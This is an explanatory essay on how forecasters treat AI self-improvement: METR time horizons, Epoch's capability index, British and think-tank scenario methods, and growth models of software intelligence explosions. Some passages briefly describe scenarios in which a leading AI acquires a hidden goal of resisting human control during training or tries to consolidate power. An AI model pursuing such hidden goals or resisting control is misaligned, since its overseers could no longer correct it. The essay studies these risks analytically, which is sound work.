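# AI self-improvement as a driver in long-range scenarios, and how forecasters estimate it

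## What AI self-improvement means and how its pace is measured

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems. In the weak form, engineers at AI companies routinely use AI models to help write the code that trains the next model. In the strong form, which nobody has yet demonstrated, an AI system would design and train its own successor without human help, and the successor would then do the same. Anyone who writes a scenario of society's next few decades has to decide how far AI will move from the weak form toward the strong one, because much of the rest of the scenario depends on it.

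*Self-improvement capacity* is the share of the work of making better AI that AI systems can do without human intervention. *Pace* is how fast AI capabilities change, measured on a stated scale. People tend to conflate the two because capacity is usually expected to drive pace, but a scenario that specifies only one leaves the other open. A company could hand all of its research to AI systems and find that progress barely quickens, because the remaining ideas are hard to find or the chips for testing them are scarce. Its developers may then no longer understand what they are building, but they would have plenty of time to consider the problem. Capabilities could also climb quickly for years while people did most of the thinking, as long as investors kept paying for more chips and staff. Developers would then understand their systems fairly well but have little time to deal with problems,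 and progress would slow when funding did.

The combination of high capacity and high pace draws the most attention. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Even then, the change may be limited in *scope*, the number of areas of the economy and society it reaches, because rapid gains in writing and testing code need not carry over to hospitals or building sites.

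### What AI can and cannot supply

Progress in AI draws on compute (the processing power of specialised chips), data, human labour and algorithms. Algorithms are unusual among these inputs because research both produces and uses them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

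AI can most directly supply the labour, by proposing changes to training methods, writing the code, running the tests and reading the results. That labour also produces better algorithms. AI can supply data more easily in some fields than in others. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that in chess or formal mathematics, a machine can generate unlimited training examples and check them almost perfectly. It can't do this where success is slow to confirm or people disagree about what counts as success.

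AI research can get more compute out of the chips a company already owns, but additional chips require factories, electricity and money. AI contributes to those only indirectly, when revenue from better models pays for more hardware. Research also uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A company that multiplied its researchers a thousandfold by running copies of an AI model would still have the same chips to test their ideas on.

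Economists call a quantity *exogenous* if it comes from outside the model and *endogenous* if the model's other variables determine it. Someone planning a drive takes the speed of traffic as given, so they treat it as exogenous. An engineer deciding whether to widen the road has to treat speed as endogenous, because a faster road attracts more cars, which slow it down again. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their basic model, but make it endogenous in an extended one by letting AI revenue pay for chips. A scenario author who assumes that capabilities double every year is treating the pace of progress as exogenous.

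### From assistant to sole researcher

*AI R&D automation* means AI systems taking over, to varying degrees, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. At the low end, AI is an assistant. A person picks the problem, and the model writes a function or looks for a bug. The natural measure at this end is *uplift*, how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. It is easy to read too much into uplift, because doubling programmers' speed does not double the rate at which their company's models improve if something other than programming was limiting progress.

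Further along, AI does whole tasks under supervision. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI model, as an ordinary user, to train from scratch as large a language model as its environment allowed. It did so from that single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little compute. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the steps of building AI, but he doesn't take this as evidence that it can come up with radically new ideas about how to build it.

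At the high end no human takes part, but there are still degrees of AI capability. Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed three milestones, which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a catalogue of the field's vocabulary. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could just barely keep a field going without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing all the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. On this account, research without humans becomes possible well before any company would want it.

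Progress can speed up before full automation. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that this earlier acceleration could be substantial. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November METR had concluded that the pace of progress at Anthropic was very roughly double that of earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

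The best-known term in this area, *recursive self-improvement*, has no settled place on the range. Its common core is AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Beyond that, authors differ on whether humans must be out of the loop:

- The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses it for AI systems helping to train their successors, which already happens.
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* asks for a compounding loop, in which the improved system makes the next improvement, but has no requirement that people be absent.
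- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), keep the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark, writing alone that same month, allowed two versions, a "maximalist" one like this and a "prosaic" one in which AI companies merely see their productivity compound.
- A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, cuts the matter differently. In its "easy" version AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI. In its "hard" version a system rewrites itself and keeps its memories and goals.

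The definition matters in practice. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The participants' conditions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. They soon found that they had to be clearer about the term, including whether it still applies if humans do some of the steps, only supply hardware, or approve each proposal. Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that people pictured quite different outcomes, but with a shared definition they would at least have noticed this earlier.

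### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans would ever need to make.

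The argument is hard to fault up to the word "unquestionably". But even if one machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that is false, and each gain leads to a smaller one, machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion.

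The definitions used by Cunningham and colleagues reflect this gap. *R&D automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. (Companies might still employ the humans because of regulation or slowness to change.) *Self-sustaining acceleration* is a separate condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in exogenous inputs such as human labour and training compute. They use *intelligence explosion* only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This is much stricter than the common meaning, a very fast rise in capabilities driven by the feedback of AI on AI research.

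Suppose a company automates all of its research, keeps its stock of chips fixed, and doubles its algorithmic efficiency in twelve months. If the next doubling takes ten months and the one after that eight, the acceleration is sustaining itself. If they take fifteen and then twenty months, progress is slowing even though research is fully automated. Acceleration can also start while a fixed number of people still do part of the work, provided that AI's contribution grows strongly enough. So "AI will automate AI research" and "AI progress will keep accelerating" are different forecasts, and evidence for the first is only partial evidence for the second. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

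Later writers argued less about whether AI would transform the world than about how abruptly. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most usable definition of *slow* and *fast takeoff*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The name "slow" is somewhat misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than anything people now living have seen. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy doubled about every fifteen years. Slow takeoff differs from fast takeoff in giving warning. Because Christiano's test uses economic output, it reflects the scope of AI's effects as well as their pace. An AI system that improved rapidly inside one laboratory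 but changed nothing outside it would not count as a takeoff.

### Two yardsticks of pace

To say how fast AI is changing, a forecaster needs a scale, and two have become standard.

METR's measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success for any human task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work by itself.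 AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of them and failed every time on another third.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, as Naam reports, an 80% horizon of about three hours. METR could give only a minimum for the 50% horizon because it had run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the expanded task suite as nearly saturated, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

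The tasks are also tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, and METR compares the result to what a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do. METR's researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. Naam compares the benchmark with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. The 80% horizon on those tasks was roughly 15 minutes in July 2026, while he infers a horizon of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its benchmark scores. He concedes that the tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap is a lot to attribute to that difference. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is widening.

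In November METR extended the measure with new evaluations, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include tasks far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, after an earlier trend in which the horizon doubled every four months. Judgement lags behind, and when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

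METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps, so progress can be quite uneven even when the doubling time is steady.

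The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a poor way to track progress over time, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one, strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, and few models have taken the same set. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, as an exam board can rank pupils who sat different papers. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, lists a score of 167, against 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. The 167 dates from September, and by December Zvi, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

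An index of this kind can keep measuring progress after models reach the top of one test, because Epoch can add harder ones. Like the tests it combines, it favours questions whose answers a machine can mark, and a point on it has no everyday meaning. Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam quotes, is that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra imply a horizon about ten times as long, but METR's older tasks could not be used to check the rule in that range.

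If five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, as the rule of thumb suggests, then models that form a straight line on the ECI form an exponential curve on the time horizon. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which every one-unit step represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, the claim that AI progress is accelerating has no definite meaning until the person making it names the measure. It is much easier to hold forecasters to a prediction that a particular time horizon will pass a given length by a given date.

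## How scenario studies set the speed of self-improvement

A scenario study describes several possible futures so that planners can test their decisions against each one. To choose which futures to describe, a team lists the *drivers*, the factors that could shape the outcome, and picks the *critical uncertainties*, the drivers it judges both influential and hard to predict. It gives each uncertainty a few levels, such as "slow" and "fast", combines the levels, discards contradictory combinations, and writes narratives for a handful of the rest. The speed at which AI improves itself is usually one of these levels, or part of one, so the team chooses it before writing the narratives.

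Specialists call this combining and discarding *morphological analysis*. A small example has three drivers: the share of AI research that AI does (three levels), whether capabilities take off gradually or abruptly, and whether one developer or many control the leading systems. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 futures. The analyst checks whether each pair of levels from different drivers can occur together. Suppose she rules out two pairs. She reasons that an abrupt takeoff can't happen while AI only assists people, because nothing would cause the jump. She also reasons that it can't happen while many developers control the leading systems, because the first to accelerate would leave the others behind.

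| AI's share of AI research | Gradual, one developer | Gradual, many developers | Abrupt, one developer | Abrupt, many developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists people | Keep | Keep | Drop: nothing causes the jump | Drop: both reasons |
| AI does most of the work, people direct it | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop: rivals fall behind |
| AI does all of the work | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop: rivals fall behind |

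Eight futures remain. An analyst who thinks full automation must cause sudden acceleration would also remove the two gradual futures in the bottom row. The final set would then include full automation only with an abrupt takeoff, and readers might mistake that assumption for a finding. Yet scarce chips could keep progress gradual even with full automation. The two judgments in the table are also debatable. People could discover a far better training method by chance with little help from AI, and rivals could keep up with a leader by stealing its models.

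Checking pairs of levels instead of whole futures makes large problems manageable. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used 14 drivers, including takeoff speed, with 47 levels in total. It counted 15,116,544 possible futures. (The numbers of levels multiplied to get this total add up to 46, so one level was left out, but the order of magnitude is right.) The 47 levels form only about a thousand pairs.

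All three authors were affiliated with the US National Intelligence University. They took their values from a survey in which experts in the public and private sectors rated the likelihood and impact of every level. The experts were more uncertain about a single powerful AI agent, confident that many agents would operate side by side, and more concerned about AI systems that seek influence or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

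Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of outcomes by averaging the two outcomes' ratings, which is a poor guide to how likely they are to occur together. If experts gave a fast takeoff a 20% chance and the survival of current AI methods an 80% chance, the average would be 50%, but the chance of both could be at most 20%. The survey used a rating scale rather than percentages, so the averages may still help to rank pairs for attention. But they can't show whether current methods make a fast takeoff more or less likely, which is what a scenario author would want to know.

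### From wildcard to main driver

The British government has built two sets of scenarios for 2030, and self-improvement, marginal in the first, is central to the second. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, the earlier set, was prepared by the Government Office for Science for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published in April 2025. With help from more than 70 experts, the office identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It gave each of the five two extreme levels, which produced 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and the experts' votes helped to choose the final five scenarios. The office conceded that two levels per uncertainty were unrealistic and restored detail in the narratives.

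Self-improvement had no scale of its own and was included in the scale for capability. At the low end, AI responds to requests under human supervision and does not improve itself. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, acts without human input, sets its own goals, operates in the physical world and improves itself. An AI system that could do all of AI research but couldn't control a robot fitted neither end. There was also little evidence of self-improvement in 2023. One of the few examples was RoboCat, a Google DeepMind agent for robotics that generated its own training data. The office listed recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence as a *wildcard*, a possible but unlikely development by 2030 that policymakers could use as a shock to test their plans.

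In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has six critical uncertainties, now that the effect on jobs is counted separately, and each has a scale of one to five. It names automated AI research as a component of capability, and this component is a major difference between the three trajectories on which the five scenarios are based.

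| Trajectory to 2030 | AI's part in AI research | Pace of progress | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (capability 1) | Speeds it up but does not fully automate it | Slows, for reasons such as scarce chips, scarce data or the limits of current designs | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continuation (capability 3) | Automates a large proportion, with diminishing returns | Stays rapid, though chips and good data increasingly limit it | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
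| Take-off (capability 5) | Automated research sets off rapid recursive improvement | Accelerates dramatically | Take-Off |

The whole scale has shifted upward. The lowest level in the first set was AI that does not improve itself. In the second set, it is AI that writes nearly all code, speeds up AI research and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of two working days about half the time in May 2026, a month before the second set came out. The office may have had higher reliability in mind, but for software at least, its slowest scenario was not far from what AI could already do.

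In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and make decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems, with China close behind. The best system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control during training, and people dismiss the warnings under the pressure of the race. The scenario scores five for capability but one each for security and global cooperation.

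In the first set, two scenarios scored five for capability, and one of these, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored four out of five for safety. For the second set, the Government Office for Science merged the two and lowered safety to one, so no scenario in that set has AI research taking off while the systems stay under control. The office points out that security measures tend to lag behind capability, so the merger may reflect what is likely, but the office also says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of the exercise. A department can't use the second set to see what fast self-improvement alone would do to its plans, because it comes combined with an arms race and a hostile AI system.

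The evidence behind the levels came from desk research, workshops and peer review. On automated AI research, the office cites developers' existing use of AI and at least one moderate breakthrough that AI made possible. It thinks full automation would probably require AI to have original ideas and to do work whose success is hard to check. Otherwise, even a highly automated laboratory could move only as fast as people made decisions.

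The office bases its estimate of pace partly on METR's time horizons, but it gives two conflicting growth rates. It reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling roughly every three months, while an annex gives an older rate of one doubling every seven months. If the horizon grew for three more years, until early 2029, when Take-Off begins, it would reach about eleven working weeks at the slower rate and about 25 working years at the faster one. Neither is a serious forecast, since METR's measure already becomes less reliable at 16 hours, but the choice of rate would greatly affect any attempt to date a takeoff. The office avoids choosing by describing its trajectories in words, and it states that they do not extrapolate any single benchmark. It uses expert judgement to place the takeoff in 2029.

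### A threefold speed-up as the threshold

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to define its levels more tightly. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), it narrowed 25 drivers to nine and framed each as a yes-or-no question, which allows 512 combinations of answers. One of the nine is automated AI R&D. The answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for that.

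Despite its name, this driver measures the pace of research, not the share of it that AI does. Full automation might not meet the threshold if chips were scarce, while a laboratory where people still did part of the work could meet it. The threshold at least gives outsiders something to check. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had very roughly doubled would fall short of it.

The team considered a separate driver for abruptness, "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team left it out of its nine drivers because it would mostly increase the chance that AI systems pursue the wrong goals. That is an odd reason in a study for policymakers, since such a fast jump would also leave governments no time to act, whatever goals the AI had.

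The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China without automated AI R&D, because AI would probably not become enough of a security priority. The British office, which like the Centre consulted experts, kept a similar combination. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI has the lowest capability score, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, and conflict in East Asia interrupts the supply of chips. The Centre defines an arms race more strictly, requiring both governments to launch projects of over $10 billion in pursuit of a decisive advantage. But governments can spend that much in the hope of a breakthrough, before there is one.

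The think tank also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider these futures unlikely. The British office likewise left largely benign futures out of its first set so that every scenario would give policymakers a problem to solve. These choices are reasonable for a planning exercise, but they mean that the number of grim scenarios in a set does not show how likely a grim future is.

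The think tank's five final scenarios were Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. Twenty outside experts commented on them, and the team deliberately invited nobody with direct ties to industry. Late in the work, the team revised one ending of Take-off to include developers in many countries, in response to strong Chinese models that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek's. The revised ending falls in the "abrupt, many developers" column, which looked easy to rule out in the small example.

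The think tank also charted how far AI research is automated in each scenario, using RE-Bench, METR's test of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of zero matches the starting solution and a score of one matches a strong reference solution. The charts start from 0.75, the best score of 2024, and add roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. The think tank projected the computing power used for the largest training run in much the same way, with initial growth of 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. It wrote the narratives first and derived the numbers from them, so the curves can't be evidence for the narratives. It calls the RE-Bench figures demonstrative and advises readers to compare the scenarios with one another rather than rely on any single value.

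The think tank presented Take-off as its fastest scenario, but the scenario's RE-Bench score for the end of 2025, 1.21, was the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. Readers can easily assume that the middle scenario is the most probable one when a study gives no likelihoods.

### Where the method strains

Expert judgement enters at every stage, from the list of drivers to the final vote, so the scores are imprecise. For Slow Burn, access to AI is three out of five in the British narrative but two in the annex that explains the changes since the first set. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions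 about timelines and risk. A team that invites a different dozen experts may therefore get a different level.

The studies are not really independent, so agreement between them on the same levels is weaker evidence than it looks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised both the think tank and the British office. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also advised the think tank, which took some of its upper limits on computing power from *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast progress. Kokotajlo gave feedback on the RAND review as well. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it probably improved each study.

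Morphological analysis works best when the drivers are independent, and in AI they aren't. The Centre for Future Generations chose its nine drivers to be as causally independent as possible, but still had to discard combinations because some drivers depend on others. The British office publishes tables of links between drivers. Higher capability, for instance, tends to go with fewer companies in control, weaker security and less cooperation between countries. The tables give the direction of each link but not its strength or timing, so they can help a team choose a coherent end state for 2030, but not work out how an arms race in 2028 would change the speed of AI research in 2029.

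Scenario authors decide for themselves how much events change the pace of AI development. In the think tank's Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident in 2028 slows the growth of training compute, but another author could write the same incident and have companies carry on almost as before. An invasion of Taiwan also slows compute growth in one ending of Arms Race, and AI systems trying to consolidate their power speed it up in one ending of Take-off.

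Checking combinations two at a time can also miss contradictions that need three parts. Suppose one developer is far ahead, a rival government is determined to catch up, and that government is able to steal the developer's models. Any two of these can last together, but all three can't, because the government would steal the models and erase the lead. The think tank did check some groups of three, but one of its rulings depends on how a narrow lead is defined. It ruled out the combination of a clear front-runner at least a year ahead of everyone, a narrow American lead over China, and no treaty in force. Its list of drivers defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the ruling describes the same driver as a lead of at least a year. If the front-runner is American, the combination is contradictory only under the first definition.

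Each step added to a scenario also makes the whole less probable, even though the extra detail can make it more vivid and easier to believe. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the full story has a chance of about 26%. Take-Off needs automated research to accelerate progress, the US government to join forces with the companies, developers to stop releasing open models, the leading system to acquire hidden goals, and people to ignore the signs. Even if each step is plausible, it doesn't follow that this version of 2030 is likely, or that a takeoff would have to look like this.

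### Planning without odds

Defenders of the method would answer that scenarios don't need probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that the situation is so uncertain that even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities will resolve this. Policymakers can still check which scenarios each plan would fail in. A plan that works in both Slow Burn and Take-Off is worth having whichever comes closer to the truth. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, so that readers would take each one seriously.

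Sarma and colleagues make a similar case by comparison with defence planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They look for situations that are plausible, consequential and demanding. In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the same way, to structure scenarios rather than as single dates to plan around. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance.

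This is a good defence for measures that are cheap or useful in most futures, but it is less convincing for expensive measures that help in only one. A government deciding whether to spend billions preparing for a takeoff has to weigh that against hospitals and schools, which requires at least a rough idea of the odds. Sarma and colleagues partly get around this with triggers. Agencies prepare a response in advance and act when an indicator crosses a line, for example when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues call how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But AI companies are best placed to measure it, and competition gives each of them a reason to keep the figure private.

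The gaps that the review lists suggest that more reliable odds will not come soon. Forecasters have no stock of resolved predictions about AGI on which to check their record. Benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release. Outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest models can do, and few independent researchers have tested the takeoff models that shape expectations and investment. The review itself is unusual in that language models did most of the drafting, as its authors disclose, while people directed, checked and revised the text. Its list of gaps is easy enough to confirm from other sources, but its general statements about the field deserve some caution.

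A stress test also covers only the scenarios it includes. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the second British set of scenarios for its own planning and treated high AI capability as a baseline, because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out both slowdown scenarios. This makes the exercise more relevant to the department's question, but it can't show what would happen to a hospital plan that relied on capable AI if progress slowed.

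Both full sets of scenarios also omit a future in which AI takes over all the research but progress stays moderate. In the three British trajectories, AI's share of the research and the pace of progress rise together. The middle one comes closest to separating them, because AI does a large part of the research but returns diminish. The think tank's threefold threshold can't capture the missing future, so governments can't use either set to rehearse for it.

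## Growth models of when self-improvement sustains itself

Growth models derive the pace of AI progress from other quantities instead of setting it by judgement, as scenario teams do. Economists developed these models to explain how research makes economies richer. Applied to AI, they compare how fast AI systems become better researchers with how fast the remaining improvements become harder to find.

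Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show when self-improvement sustains itself. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (six, then eighteen), the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (three, then 4.5), the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson call the second case a *software intelligence explosion* because it needs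 no new hardware.

### One equation and a threshold

Let S be the level of AI software, which covers everything that makes AI capable apart from the chips: algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs that developers build around a model. Eth and Davidson choose a convenient unit for it. Software has doubled when AI can do as much research on the same chips as twice as many copies of the old AI could. Let R be research effort. Then:

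growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures losses from working in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 52% more progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces about 29% less growth each time software doubles.

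With a fixed number of human researchers, progress keeps slowing indefinitely. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows λ/β times as fast as effort does. This ratio, r, is called the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, research effort rises in proportion to software, so S can replace R in the equation. The growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The following numbers are illustrative, with β at 0.5 in both columns.

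| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | About 93% | About 107% |
| Time for ten doublings, in multiples of the first | 7.5 | 14 |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | About 15 times the first | Never |

If the first doubling took six months, software in the left column would become infinitely good after about seven and a half years. Nobody expects that, so the equation must fail at some point. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do, but they think those limits are far off. Developers had already used close to 10^26 operations to train the largest models, while rough estimates suggest a human brain performs about 10^24 between birth and adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient.

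The distance to the limits matters most when r is slightly above 1. In the left column, software has to improve about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles. If software reached its limit at that point, the "explosion" would end at twice its starting pace. The two columns would also be hard to tell apart early on, since the second doubling takes 93% as long as the first in the left column and 107% as long in the right.

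The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how sharply. Eth and Davidson leave out the losses from doing research in parallel, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 89% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first, instead of fifteen times. They acknowledge that their simplification exaggerates the difference between high and low values of r.

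Full automation would also speed up progress at the start, whatever the value of r. They estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that soon after full automation AI could do the work of millions of top researchers. They guess that efficiency would then double every one or two months, instead of about every six. In the equation with λ at 0.6, progress would be six times as fast if research effort rose about twentyfold.

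A fizzle that starts this fast could still be dramatic. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from better software and more hardware combined, though it would come when AI could already do all of AI research. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. After reviewing historical data on r, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene.

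### When people still do part of the work

AI could do part of the research long before it does all of it. The simplest way to include this is to multiply the human and AI inputs together, in a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

R = (human effort)^(1−a) × (AI effort)^a

Here a is AI's share of research input, the closest thing in these models to self-improvement capacity. If human effort stays fixed, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by a%. Growth then speeds up only if a × r is above 1.

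Capacity and returns can therefore make up for each other. If r is 3, acceleration begins once AI's share of the input passes one third. If r is 2, AI has to supply more than half, and if r is 1.2, more than 83%. If r is 0.8, even full automation is not enough. A scenario author who assumes that acceleration begins exactly when AI replaces the last human researcher implicitly assumes that r is very close to 1.

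Uplift and the proportion of code that AI writes are both poor guides to AI's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's share of research effort equals its share of spending. The budget includes chips for experiments, so AI's share could stay below 1 even at a company with no human researchers.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

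The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough AI effort can make up for any shortage of human effort, which isn't true of many research tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps of one day each, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project now takes one day instead of ten, and making AI faster at those nine steps won't shorten it any further.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) centres on this objection. It draws on the economist William Baumol's argument that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. The paper treats AI as the continuation of a long history of automation that includes looms, steam engines and computers, and says it may eventually automate research as well. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining ones increasingly limit overall growth.

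In an appendix to an earlier version of the chapter, Aghion and colleagues find that AI could slow growth or even end it if some steps in innovation still require people. AI would make it easier for competitors to take business from innovators, which would discourage investment in new ideas.

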